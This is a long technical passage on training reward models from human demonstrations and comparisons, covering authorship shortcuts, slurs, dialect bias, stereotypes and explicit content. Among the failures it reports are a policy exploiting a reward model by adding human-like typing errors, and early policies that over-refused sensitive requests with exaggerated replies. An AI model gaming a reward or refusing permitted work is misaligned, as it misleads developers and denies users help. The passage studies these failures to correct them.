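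The developer now shows an annotator two replies that differ only in whether they apologise, and the annotator picks the one that does. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this raises the probability that people like apologies to 98%. The annotator also compares two replies that differ only in contractions and picks the one without them. This single choice lowers the probability that people like contractions back to 50%, cancelling the evidence from the two demonstrations.

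Bıyık and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people demonstrate, collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as collecting them last. This is because a demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but a question is more useful when the system can choose it based on what it has already learned. They also found that an earlier method, which chose the questions whose answers were hardest to predict, gives its highest score to a question with two identical options. Their replacement chooses questions whose answers the system can't predict but a person can give easily, and it stops asking when the expected information is no longer worth the person's time.

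The DemPref paper reports that, in simulations and studies with a robot arm, the method learned people's preferences more efficiently from demonstrations and comparisons together than from either alone. It would need some adaptation for language models, because it assumes a short list of known features and tracks probabilities over their possible weights, which is infeasible for a network with billions of weights. A rough equivalent would be to train the reward model on pairs built from demonstrations, then on human comparisons chosen to isolate one aspect of tone at a time.

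Bıyık and colleagues give another reason not to rely on demonstrations alone. They cite research suggesting that people want autonomous cars to drive more timidly than they themselves drive. The same may be true of tone. An annotator rushing through complaints might write more curtly than they would like to be written to, and a comparison lets them judge the reply as a reader.

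## When the reward model detects the author instead of the tone

When a developer automatically ranks demonstrations above a model's answers, any feature that reveals whether a person or the model wrote an answer also predicts the label, even if every annotator writes courteously. People make typing errors and mix very short sentences with long ones, while chatbots open with stock phrases such as "I understand your frustration" and use bullet points. A reward model that relies on these cues can rank almost every training pair correctly without measuring courtesy.

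The cues that distinguish human answers from model answers are easy to find. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell people's answers on online forums from answers by two open chatbot models. Its only input was the text, cut to the same length. Given one answer of each kind, it scored the human one higher more than 99% of the time.

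### A cue that predicts better than courtesy

Suppose a reward model has two features, courtesy and whether an answer looks typed by hand. In 99% of the pairs only the demonstration looks typed by hand, and in the other 1% only the model's answer does. The demonstration is the more courteous answer in 70% of the pairs, and the model's answer is in the other 30%. If the two features are otherwise unrelated, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest with a weight of log(0.99/0.01), or 4.60, on looking typed by hand and log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, on courtesy. A rude answer that looks typed by hand then scores 3.75 points higher than a courteous one that doesn't, so the reward model assigns a 98% probability to people preferring the rude one.

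| What the reward model uses | Lowest possible average loss |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.693 |
| Courtesy alone | 0.611 |
| The cue alone | 0.056 |
| Both | 0.053 |

Learning courtesy lowers the loss by 0.082 if the model has no other feature to use, but by only 0.003 once it has learned the authorship cue. The loss does not depend on which of the two the developer cares about. If the cue predicted the label every time, its weight would grow without limit and courtesy would contribute nothing.

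When reinforcement learning starts, hardly any of the policy's answers look typed by hand, so that cue rarely affects the ranking and the small weight on courtesy decides it. But if the policy happens to make a typing error that the reward model scores as human-written, the error adds 4.60 points, more than five times as much as courtesy, and training will produce more errors. PARED's discriminators had some protection against this, because none of their eight features recorded typing errors.

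### A test that exposes the shortcut

Checking the reward model on new pairs of the same kind won't reveal the problem, because the cue works just as well there. The developer needs pairs in which authorship and tone point in opposite directions, such as a courteous answer from a model and a rude one from a person, both with the same facts about the refund. These are the scores in the example:

| | Courteous | Rude |
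|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 5.45 | 4.60 |
| A model wrote it | 0.85 | 0 |

This reward model scores both human answers above both machine answers, whereas one that had learned tone would score both courteous answers above both rude ones. With all four kinds of answer, the developer can also measure each effect separately. Courtesy adds 0.85 to the score whoever wrote the answer, and human authorship adds 4.60 in either tone.

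The rude human answers should come from people who were actually being rude, or at least from annotators who can imitate them well, because exaggerated rudeness would make the test too easy.

### Taking the chosen answers from the policy

In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) propose leaving the demonstrations out of the pairs. They first fine-tune the policy on the demonstrations, then use the fine-tuned policy to write the chosen answers and the original policy to write the rejected ones. Both sets of answers come from nearly the same model, so the reward model has fewer irrelevant differences to learn from.

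They argue that pairing demonstrations with the fine-tuned policy's answers would be the worst choice. Fine-tuning has already made those answers more like the demonstrations in the ways that matter, so the remaining differences are mostly ones of authorship, such as word choice and format. If so, the better the policy gets, the more likely the reward model is to detect the author instead of the tone.

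Sun and van der Schaar tested this on prompts about harmlessness and helpfulness, using two small policies, GPT-2 and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Each reward model picked the best of several answers from the fine-tuned policy, and published reward models scored the picks. The reward model trained on the two policies' answers did better than either reward model trained with demonstrations as the chosen answers.

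GPT-4 then compared the demonstration-trained reward model's picks with the fine-tuned policy's ordinary answers. On harmlessness, the picks won 68% of the time and lost 18%. On helpfulness, they won 93% and lost 3%. Against picks by a reward model trained on ordinary human comparisons, they won 42% and lost 23% on harmlessness, but won 32% and lost 38% on helpfulness.

GPT-4, the judge, had also written the demonstrations, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. The study therefore shows the problem only with text from two language models. Human writing probably differs from a model's in more ways than one model's writing differs from another's.

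### Spoiling the expert's answer

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) addresses the same problem with worked solutions to mathematical, medical and scientific questions. If every expert solution counts as good and every solution from the policy counts as bad, the reward model learns the expert's writing style.

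Their method uses solutions from both the expert and the policy as good examples and as bad ones. The good examples are the expert's solutions and any of the policy's solutions that reach the same final answer. The bad examples are the policy's other solutions and corrupted copies of the expert's. For school arithmetic, where people had written the solutions, a program corrupted them by changing numbers, flipping plus and minus signs, or swapping the final answer with an earlier figure. The wording stayed the same, so the reward model could no longer separate good examples from bad ones by style.

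Fanconi and colleagues added these steps one at a time with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen on the arithmetic problems:

| Training data for the reward model | Correlation of reward with correctness | Policy's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Labels by author only | 0.18 | 31% |
| Labels by final answer | 0.47 | 56% |
| Labels by final answer, plus corrupted solutions | 0.54 | 56% |

The reward's correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 with the first method to 0.11 with the last. Corrupted solutions didn't make the trained policy more accurate, but they made the reward model better at choosing among 16 of the policy's solutions. The reward model's picks were 18 percentage points more accurate than random ones with the corrupted solutions, compared with 8 points without them.

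### Do these repairs work for tone?

Both repairs treat style as a nuisance, but tone is part of style. A reward model that learns how the expert writes has failed to learn to judge arithmetic, but it may have learned some of the tone a billing desk wants, along with the expert's typing errors.

Replacing the demonstrations with the fine-tuned policy's answers removes only the habits that the policy fails to copy. Suppose 50% of the demonstrations contain a typing error and 90% open courteously, compared with 1% and 40% of the original policy's answers. A classifier trained to tell the demonstrations from the original policy's answers would give typing errors a weight of 4.60 and courtesy a weight of 2.60, if the two features are unrelated. If fine-tuning copies the courtesy fully but raises the rate of typing errors only to 2%, the replacement lowers the weight on errors to 0.70 and leaves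 the weight on courtesy at 2.60.

That is a favourable case. An easily copied habit, such as signing off with "Cheers", would survive along with the courtesy. Sun and van der Schaar didn't measure which habits survived.

Matching final answers doesn't help with tone. A program may be able to check the refund in a reply to a complaint, but a rude reply can contain the correct refund too. The developer would need people to judge the tone of the policy's answers, which brings back the human labor that comparisons require.

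Corruption transfers better if the developer reverses it, keeping the facts and the author's habits but spoiling the tone. The annotator who apologised for the double charge could also write a rude version, such as "We charged you twice. The refund's on its way. Writing three times won't speed it up." Both versions have the same author, so authorship cues largely cancel out, as they do when both answers in a pair are human edits. If a language model wrote only the rude version, its habits would appear only in the rejected answers, and the reward model could use them as a shortcut again. To avoid this, the language model would have to rewrite the courteous version as well.

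### Reward models that prefer machine text

Reward models trained on ordinary comparisons tend to have the opposite bias. Their training data usually contains only model-written answers, so the loss doesn't depend on whether a human or a machine wrote the text, but their scores still differ between the two. Lee, Tack and Shin (2024), in *ReMoDetect*, found that an existing reward model could detect machine text because it scored chatbots' writing higher than people's. On creative writing, it scored a text by GPT-4 above a human one about 93% of the time. This bias is much broader than the slight preference reward models show for their own base model's answers.

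Lee and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, which can make a trait stronger in a chatbot's text than in human writing if reward models score that trait highly. If patience scores well, for instance, a chatbot can sound patient in every sentence.

Some of the extra score may be deserved. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (Rosset, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model trained only on people's votes for human-written forum answers. The model gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly. So a reward model can also undervalue machine text, depending on whose writing it learned from.

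To put both kinds of author on one scale, Rosset and colleagues built pairs that each isolate one quality. For relevance, they used a human answer to a different but related question as the rejected answer, favoring popular answers when choosing it. Both answers in the pair then had human authors and similar polish, but only one addressed the question. They also had people check each kind of pair, and dropped those in which people preferred the intended winner less than 70% of the time.

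### Training on human stories

The clearest evidence from human-written text comes from stories. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,133 story prompts, each with one preferred story and three others, so guessing would score 25%. The best existing system, GPT-4o acting as a judge, scored 66.3%. The best existing dedicated reward model scored 49.7%, and several scored below 25%.

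Existing reward models did much worse when a person had written the preferred story. One scoring method based on a language model chose correctly 94% of the time when models had written all four stories, but 54% of the time when a person had written the preferred one. The figures aren't quite comparable. Language models helped to label the first group, which favours a language model as judge. For the second group, the researchers assumed that the human story was best and asked annotators only to confirm it. They dropped 91 of the 600 cases because the annotators were unsure.

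Xia and colleagues then tried to fix this by training a reward model with human stories as the chosen answers and machine stories as the rejected ones. The model scored below 30%, hardly better than guessing. They suspect it relied on superficial differences in language instead of quality, though they didn't test this directly.

Their final training set of about 100,000 pairs used human writing in less obvious ways:

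- In about 6,000 pairs, people wrote both stories, and the one with more readers was the chosen one.
- In about 10,000 pairs, models wrote both stories, but the chosen one came from a model that had seen the human version.
- In about 30,000 pairs, the chosen story was human, and the rejected one was the same story after a model had rewritten part of it, for example by changing its ending or emotional tone.

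Models wrote both stories in the remaining pairs. A reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained on this data reached 75.0% accuracy, and it did better than existing models when the preferred story was human-written. The partial rewrites seem to have mattered most. Replacing them with ordinary pairs of machine-written stories reduced accuracy to 69.9%, a larger drop than replacing either of the other two kinds.

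The shortcut may not have gone away completely. The stories the Qwen reward model chose scored about 12% higher than the stories people preferred on the researchers' measure of unusually short and long sentences. Uneven sentence lengths are typical of human writing, so the model may still be using them as a sign of quality.

### What people write and what they prefer

An authorship detector would still be a useful reward model if people preferred answers that sound human. Yuan and colleagues tested this with three copies of a Qwen chatbot, each fine-tuned on a different set of human answers. They scored an answer by how much more probable it was under the fine-tuned copy than under the original:

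human-likeness = log π_human(answer | prompt) − log π₀(answer | prompt)

This estimates the same ratio as the log-odds of an ideal discriminator. All three copies scored the human answer higher than the chatbot's answer to the same question almost every time.

The researchers then applied the scores to 5,000 human comparisons from each of three datasets and found that they only weakly predicted which answer people had preferred. Among answers of similar length, the scores did no better than chance, and sometimes worse. These estimates are rough because only 370 to 810 comparisons per dataset remained after matching for length, but they provide no evidence that recognising a human author helps predict which answers people prefer.

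Pairs that rank human answers above machine answers would teach a reward model to favour short answers, while ordinary comparisons would teach it to favour long ones. In all three datasets, people tended to prefer the longer answer, but human-written forum answers averaged 104 or 126 words, depending on the forum, and the chatbots' averaged 202 or 287. When Yuan and colleagues used DPO to rank human answers above a chatbot's own, its answers to one forum's questions became even shorter than the human ones, but its answers to the other forum's questions changed little.

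Even when people wrote all the answers, training on preferences can also make a policy write less like people. Suppose 30% of human replies are courteous and the reference policy matches that rate. If the reward for courtesy is 0.85 and β is 1, the best policy under the KL penalty is courteous 50% of the time. Yuan and colleagues call the difference between how people write and what they prefer the Turing-test gap. This gap matters to researchers who use chatbots to simulate survey respondents, but replies from a billing desk should be more courteous than the average person's.

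### Mixing demonstrations with ordinary comparisons

Demonstration pairs favour human text, while reward models trained on ordinary comparisons favour machine text. Even if these two biases cancelled out, the reward model might learn nothing about tone from the demonstrations.

Take equal numbers of ordinary comparisons and demonstration pairs, and count only pairs in which one answer is more courteous. In the comparisons, people choose the more courteous answer 70% of the time, which on its own gives courtesy a weight of 0.85. The table shows the weight after mixing, for demonstrators who are usually more courteous than the policy and for demonstrators who are usually curter:

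| | Demonstration more courteous in 90% of its pairs | Demonstration more courteous in 40% of its pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can't tell who wrote an answer | 1.39 | 0.20 |
| Reward model can always tell | 0.85 | 0.85 |

If the reward model can't detect who wrote an answer, courteous demonstrators strengthen its preference for courtesy, and curt ones nearly erase it. If it can always detect the author, authorship explains every demonstration pair, so the weight on courtesy is the same as it would be from the comparisons alone. This prevents curt demonstrators from weakening the preference, but it also prevents courteous ones from strengthening it. The reward model also learns a large bonus for sounding human, which the policy can learn to exploit.

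Real reward models will fall between the two rows, probably nearer the second, because Yuan and colleagues' classifier recognised human text so easily. More demonstration pairs of the same kind wouldn't help, because authorship would explain those too. The developer can instead train on blind judgements of the pairs, like those suggested earlier for checking the automatic labels. If annotators choose the human answer 60% of the time, and authorship is unrelated to courtesy, the weight on authorship settles at about 0.41 instead of growing without limit. The reward model then has to use other differences, including courtesy, to predict the verdicts that authorship doesn't explain.

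## Slurs and explicit content

Blind judgements can correct a reward model's bias towards one kind of author, but they can't teach it about words that appear in neither answer. This makes prohibitions harder to demonstrate than courtesy. An annotator can demonstrate courtesy by writing an apology, which the reward model can learn from, but can only demonstrate a ban on a slur by leaving it out. The resulting answer looks the same as one written by someone who never thought about slurs.

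### Missing bad examples

In the earlier example with four features, the weight on slurs stayed at zero until a rejected answer contained one. The reward model also learns nothing from offensive text that appears on both sides of a comparison. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reproduces a case from comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic. A user asks for pranks with a pen, and the chatbot suggests several crude sexual ones. The annotator then compares two versions of the chatbot's next reply. The sexual jokes come before both versions, so the annotator's choice doesn't indicate whether the chatbot should have made them.

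A developer who samples answers from the policy may not find any slurs to reject. Suppose the policy writes a slur in one answer out of 1,000, and the developer samples 500 answers to pair with demonstrations. The chance that none of them contains a slur is 0.999^500, or about 61%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the developer needs about 3,000 samples. Yet at the same rate, a chatbot that writes a million answers a day would produce about 1,000 answers with slurs.

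One example is also weak evidence for a rule about many words. Suppose the policy uses 20 different slurs equally often. In 20,000 samples, the developer can expect about 20 slurs, but each word has a 37% chance of never appearing, so about seven of the 20 will probably be missing. A neural reward model may generalize to the missing slurs. The developer can check this by scoring answers that contain them.

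### InstructGPT's toxicity

InstructGPT's results on toxic text were mixed. Ouyang and colleagues gave their models openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments that may lead to toxic continuations. They sampled 5,000 fragments, spread evenly from harmless to very toxic, and measured the continuations with Perspective, an automatic tool that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. These are the average ratings for the largest models:

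| Model | No instruction | Told to be respectful | Told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on demonstrations | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3. It was less toxic when told to be respectful and much more toxic when told to be biased. This fits its training, in which annotators put helpfulness to the user first and the model became better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

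The model trained only on demonstrations was slightly less toxic than GPT-3 in all three conditions. In a separate test on 1,729 fragments, human raters also found it the least toxic of the three models, but they liked its continuations least and thought they followed least well from the fragments. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model wrote very short or broken text, which would have given it fewer chances to be offensive.

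All of these figures measure the behaviour of policies, not how InstructGPT's reward model scored toxic answers. The instruction to be biased changed the policy's behaviour without changing the reward model. To test the reward model itself, the researchers would have had to use it to score toxic and harmless answers to the same prompts.

### Finding answers to reject

Ouyang and colleagues proposed having annotators write adversarial prompts, which are meant to elicit a model's worst behaviour, and adding the resulting examples to the training data. If these prompts raise the rate of slurs from one in 1,000 samples to one in ten, a set of 500 samples will include about 50 with slurs. But these examples come from hostile conversations, so the reward model may still learn little about slurs in replies to ordinary questions.

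A developer can also tell a language model to write an offensive answer. This takes little effort, but the result, like rudeness written on instruction, may be easier to detect than anything the policy would write on its own.

Written negatives give the most control. An annotator writes an acceptable answer and then a second version with a slur, or a program inserts the slur from a list. The two versions are otherwise identical, so comparing them isolates the effect of the slur.

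Bad answers written by people can also expose weaknesses in a reward model that the policy's own answers miss. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe an answer about American presidential elections that Anthropic researchers wrote to be fluent but subtly wrong. Their reward model strongly preferred it to an honest admission of ignorance. They think this may be because the reward model had trained only on answers by language models. That failure concerned accuracy, but a reward model trained only on machine-written abuse might similarly miss the way people insult one another.

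All three remedies expose people to offensive text. Suppose a developer wants 1,000 rejected answers with slurs. At the policy's natural rate, annotators would have to read about a million answers to find them. Adversarial prompts that work one time in ten would reduce that to 10,000, but slurs would make up a much larger share of what annotators read. A classifier that picks out likely cases would reduce the reading further and leave annotators with almost nothing but abuse. If people write the rejected answers instead, they have to compose the abuse themselves, possibly about a group they belong to. Bai and colleagues warned their annotators about upsetting content and frequently invited them to switch to a task about helpfulness.

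Developers can reduce the need for examples by giving the reward model other information. Oprea and Bâra added an automatic toxicity score to their reward models' input. On Anthropic's comparisons, this raised the best model's accuracy from 72% to 78%, more than adding the answer's length, its similarity to the prompt or whether it was a refusal. Adding all four raised accuracy to 83%. However, a reward model that uses a toxicity score also inherits any mistakes in it, such as treating a quoted slur as an insult.

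Bai and colleagues had some success with a different kind of filter, which detects unusual requests. It rejected most strange and harmful requests, even when given few or no harmful examples. But a filter on requests can't prevent a slur in the answer to an innocent question.

### Why Anthropic's data taught avoidance

Bai and colleagues collected adversarial comparisons by having annotators try to provoke a chatbot into using toxic language or helping with a harmful plan, such as a bank robbery. At each turn, annotators saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from that reply. The first round produced about 42,000 of these comparisons, and 44,000 from other conversations in which annotators picked the more helpful reply.

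The data taught reward models to recognise harmful replies. On a separate collection of conversations, the models scored chatbot replies that other people had labelled harmful significantly lower than those labelled harmless. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper from Anthropic, policies trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were also significantly more harmless than policies trained on helpfulness alone.

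Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, telling users to seek therapy when they expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. The policies' scores on adversarial prompts were near the top of the range in the comparisons, while their scores on ordinary requests were still in the middle.

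They trace this to having annotators pick the worse reply, which then became part of the conversation. By the third or fourth turn, the chatbot had already agreed to something harmful, and both of its next replies were likely to be poor. The labels themselves lost no information, since picking the worse of two replies also identifies the better one. In a conversation that Oprea and Bâra reproduce from Anthropic's data, a user wants to play a prank on a classmate. The chosen reply suggests tricking someone gullible out of a wallet or phone, and the rejected one suggests filling a locker with dog mess. A reward model can learn from this pair that one reply is worse, but neither reply shows how to respond well.

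If the best reply to a harmful request in a reward model's training data is "I can't answer that", the model can't learn from that data to prefer anything better. A refusal is also easy to learn, since the policy only has to recognise the kind of request. Bai and colleagues wanted a chatbot that would act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps persuading the user to drop it, but their data contained hardly any examples beyond the first turn.

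They partly fixed the problem by using more ordinary requests in reinforcement learning, and planned to have annotators choose the best reply in future. An early attempt at this caused errors because annotators found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour and then reward the least harmful reply. Having one person write the provocation and another judge the replies might help.

Human demonstrations could supply the missing good replies. For example, an annotator could answer a request for a racist joke with a different joke and a short explanation, and the developer could rank this above a flat refusal. But the annotator's reply would have to be better than the policy's. When Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to write helpful conversations, annotators preferred the best policy's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. Those conversations weren't adversarial, so the comparison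 may underestimate what a skilled writer could add for requests like this one.

### Using a slur and quoting one

A good answer may contain a slur, for example when a moderator asks about a reported message or a translator needs an equally offensive equivalent for a line in a film. Philosophers distinguish between using a word, as when someone calls a neighbour a slur, and mentioning it, as when someone explains the slur's history.

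If slurs appear only in rejected answers, a reward model can't learn to distinguish quoting a slur from using it as an insult. Adding a few acceptable quotations may not be enough. Suppose there are 100 pairs, each with one answer that contains a slur and one that doesn't. In 90 pairs, the slur is an insult and the annotator rejects the answer. In the other ten, the answer quotes the slur for a moderator, and the annotator prefers it to a refusal to repeat the word. If the reward model's only feature is whether an answer contains a slur, the loss is lowest when that feature's weight is log(10/90), or −2.20. With that weight, the model predicts only a 10% chance that the useful quotation is preferred.

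Equal numbers of insults and quotations would be no better, because the weight would be zero and the insults would go unpunished. The reward model needs separate features for using and mentioning a slur, and it needs examples of both to learn their weights. A neural network can form such features, since it reads the prompt and the whole answer. These are some pairs that would help:

| Situation | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
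|---|---|---|
| A user wants an angry letter to a neighbour | Complains about the noise | Makes the same complaint and adds an ethnic slur |
| A moderator asks about a word in a reported message | Quotes the word once and explains whom it demeans | Refuses to discuss the word |
| A poet uses a reclaimed slur for their own group and wants help with the rhythm | Keeps the word in the poem and discusses the rhythm | Removes the word and scolds the poet |
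| The same poet asks for encouragement | Praises the poem | Praises the poem and calls the poet by the slur |
| A translator is subtitling a racist character's line | Gives an equivalent and notes how offensive it is | Softens the line without saying so |

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the group it demeans have adopted for themselves. Both examples with the poet are necessary because permission to keep a slur in someone's poem is different from permission to address them with it. Annotators from outside the group may not know which uses are acceptable, or may disagree about them. Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to annotators from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group.

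Some evidence suggests that reward models can take context into account. Oprea and Bâra estimated how much each word contributed to the scores of two replies to a user who drank to feel better. "Alcohol" contributed 0.72 in a reply that suggested other ways to calm down, but only 0.14 in one that expressed happiness that the user enjoyed drinking. This is a single pair of replies, and the word isn't offensive, so it shows only that a reward model can weigh the same word differently in different contexts.

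### How reward models score single words

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) also checked where slurs rank in reward models' scores. It used the same question as the study of Gemma and Llama, which asks for the greatest thing ever in one word, and had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer. Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma have about 256,000.

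In one small Gemma model, the highest score was 4.56, for "LOVE". Close to the bottom were swear words, words for murder and rape, and slurs for gay men and for people with intellectual disabilities, with the slurs scoring about −9.5. But "pathologist" scored −9.25, so a very low score does not reliably mean that a word is offensive. In a Llama model from the same developer, most of the lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues think the Gemma model's scores reflect training for harmlessness, and the Llama model's reflect training for helpfulness.

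Both models also gave very low scores to ordinary names for groups of people. The second-lowest score in the Llama model's vocabulary, −11.31, went to a standard word for gay people, below "jihadists" at −11.06. The researchers suspect that such names appear mostly in rejected answers. If a hateful answer about a group is always rejected in favor of one that avoids the subject, the group's name predicts rejection just as well as the slur does. Hate-speech detectors have had the same problem with words such as "Muslim" and "mosque". A developer can counter this by including chosen answers that mention the group in ordinary contexts, such as a reply about a wedding or a football team.

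The name of a group is an odd answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, so people might also rank it low. To check, Christian and colleagues used a website where more than 12,000 visitors had compared about 7,500 people, things and ideas. The visitors ranked "Black people" around 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors ranked "Human sexual activity" 45th, and the models ranked it 5,913th. The visitors may not be typical of the public, but that alone can't easily explain gaps of thousands of places.

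The reward models also differed greatly from one another. Their rankings of these entries had an average correlation of 0.55 with each other and 0.29 with the visitors' ranking. They matched the visitors better on the 100 entries people liked most (0.19) than on the 100 they liked least (0.08). A developer who replaces one reward model with another can't assume the new one will treat slurs or sexual terms the same way.

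Christian and colleagues suggest that the usual practice of asking annotators which answer is better may contribute to this weakness at the bottom of the ranking. People tend to focus on good features when choosing the better of two options and on bad features when rejecting one, so the usual question could leave a reward model less sensitive to differences among bad answers. Anthropic's annotators picked the worse reply in adversarial conversations, which might have helped, but the study did not compare this with asking for the better reply.

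One-word answers are a poor test of the distinction between using and mentioning a slur, because a slur given as the greatest thing ever can hardly be a quotation. Researchers would need longer answers, such as those in the table of pairs.

### Dialect and stereotypes

A reward model may also penalise people's ordinary way of speaking. African American English, a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans, has its own consistent grammar. For example, "she be working" means that she usually works. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared how reward models handled texts in this variety and in mainstream American English. The models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on average for African American English. They also often scored these texts lower than their mainstream counterparts, and favoured mainstream English replies even when the user had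 written in African American English.

Demonstrations could worsen bias against a dialect if the annotators all write mainstream English. If the dialect appears only in bad examples that a developer has elicited from the policy, the reward model may learn to penalise the dialect along with the insults. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier research in which efforts to make language models less toxic also made them worse at modelling text from under-represented groups, because of prejudiced associations in the training data.

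A direct remedy is to pair two versions of the same answer, one in each variety, and train the reward model to predict a 50% chance that either is preferred. The loss is then lowest when the two scores are equal, which teaches the model to be neutral between the varieties. Speakers of the dialect should write or check the versions, since a clumsy imitation could be offensive. Whether the chatbot should reply in the user's dialect is a separate decision, and some users might find such replies mocking.

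An answer can be discriminatory without slurs or other forbidden words. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models on safety, morality, ethics and bias, and examined five leading reward models in detail. On 1,183 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, four of the five were least accurate about discrimination. They chose the safe answer in 76% to 86% of the discrimination pairs, compared with 91% to 96% of the pairs about hazardous information.

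Their tests of stereotypes show why an average can mislead. Each reward model had to choose between a stereotypical continuation of a text and one that contradicted the stereotype. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model chose the second kind 49% of the time, which looks almost perfectly neutral. The figures by topic, converted here from the log-odds that the researchers report, are less even:

| Type of stereotype | How often the model chose the continuation against the stereotype |
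|---|---|
| Religion | 60% |
| Race | 57% |
| Profession | 42% |
| Gender | 36% |

All five models preferred gender stereotypes to some degree, but different tests of the same bias gave different results. A reward model called ArmoRM showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns in otherwise identical sentences, yet it chose the gender-stereotyped continuation about 67% of the time, more often than any of the other four.

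Avoiding stereotypes can also lead a reward model to prefer irrelevant text. Given a choice between a stereotypical continuation that fitted the text and an irrelevant sentence, four of the five models chose the stereotypical continuation in 87% to 95% of cases. The fifth, InternLM2-7B, chose the irrelevant sentence 56% of the time. It behaved like the others when explicitly instructed to continue the text, so part of its preference came from the wording of the test.

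Ghazaryan and Dönmez also checked whether models that score higher on RewardBench are less biased. Across 24 models, higher scores correlated with avoiding stereotypes about race and religion, but not about gender. The correlation came mostly from differences between families of base models, and disappeared when the researchers compared models within a family. None of their tests covers slurs, dialect or explicit content, so developers who care about these need separate tests.

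### Erotica, health advice and fiction

Sexual content raises the same problem of context as slurs. Erotica, medical advice and a scene in a novel can name the same body parts and describe the same act. A reward model that penalises the vocabulary will penalise all three. The reward models' low rankings for sexual terms suggest this is a real risk, although those rankings came from answers without context.

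To teach a reward model how explicit an answer should be, a developer needs to pair demonstrations with rejected answers that fail in opposite ways. If a user asks why sex has become painful, a good demonstration names the relevant parts of the body, lists common causes and says when to see a doctor. One rejected answer should be too vague to teach the user anything, and another should describe sex in an arousing way. If a novelist wants a tense scene between two former lovers, the chosen answer might include sex at the level of detail the writer requested. The rejected answers could be a refusal or a pornographic scene that ignores the characters.

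The developer's rules determine whether an answer to a request for erotica should be labeled chosen or rejected. InstructGPT's 2022 instructions ruled out sexual content only if the user had not asked for it. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibited erotica except in scientific, historical, news and creative contexts where sensitive content is appropriate. It prohibited sexual content involving minors in every context. An answer that an annotator wrote correctly under the 2022 instructions could therefore break the 2025 rules.

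When a rule changes, demonstrations written under the old rule still train the reward model to follow it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs in which a refusal is preferred to erotica, then decides to allow erotica for adults whose age it has verified and adds 250 pairs in which the erotica is preferred. If nothing in the prompts shows which users are verified, the loss is lowest when erotica scores 1.39 less than a refusal, because log(250/1000) is about −1.39. The reward model would then give erotica only a 20% chance of being preferred, even for verified adults.

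The developer can fix this by adding the user's status to the prompt, much as Wiliński and colleagues labelled prompts for adults or children. The old pairs then remain correct for unverified users. If the new rule applies to everyone, the developer has to remove the old pairs or reverse their labels. Reversing them is risky when the erotica was written only as a bad example, because the reward model would learn to prefer poor writing. The old demonstrations contain only refusals, so annotators would have to write new ones.

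Changing the reward model's data may still not change the policy enough. Suppose supervised fine-tuning on the old refusals has left the policy with a 1% chance of writing the erotica, and the corrected reward model scores it 2 points above a refusal. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the best policy would write it only about 7% of the time. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty would have little effect, but the policy would at first write the erotica, and so earn the higher reward, only about once in 100 attempts. The developer should therefore replace the old refusals in the supervised fine-tuning data too.

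## Politeness, warmth and the tone of refusals

Courtesy is easy to demonstrate because it is visible in nearly every human-written answer, whereas an answer doesn't show that its annotator decided to leave out a slur. But courtesy is hard to isolate, because people who make an effort to be polite tend to make an effort with the rest of the answer too. Their replies are often also longer, more careful and more agreeable.

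The link with agreement causes the most trouble. Take a customer who complains about a double charge but has misread the statement, where the second entry is only a temporary hold:

| | Agrees with the customer | Corrects the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Courteous | "I'm so sorry about the double charge. I'll refund it today." | "I'm sorry for the worry. The second entry is a temporary hold, and it will disappear by Friday." |
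| Curt | "Fine. Refund's coming." | "That's a hold. Wait until Friday." |

When a customer asks for a refund they are not owed, the best reply is a courteous correction. But if most customers in the training data are right, most good demonstrations both apologise and agree. Suppose a reward model has one feature for courtesy and one for agreement, and in every training pair one answer has both and the other has neither. People prefer the answer with both 90% of the time. Any two weights that add up to log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20, minimise the Bradley-Terry loss. If both weights start at zero, they receive identical updates and end at 1.10 each. A courteous reply that wrongly promises the refund then scores 2.20, while the courteous correction scores 1.10, the same as curt agreement. The reward model therefore predicts a 75% chance that people will prefer the wrong reply to the courteous correction.

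More pairs of the same kind won't help. The developer needs pairs about mistaken customers in which the preferred reply corrects the customer courteously, or human edits that change a reply's tone but not its content.

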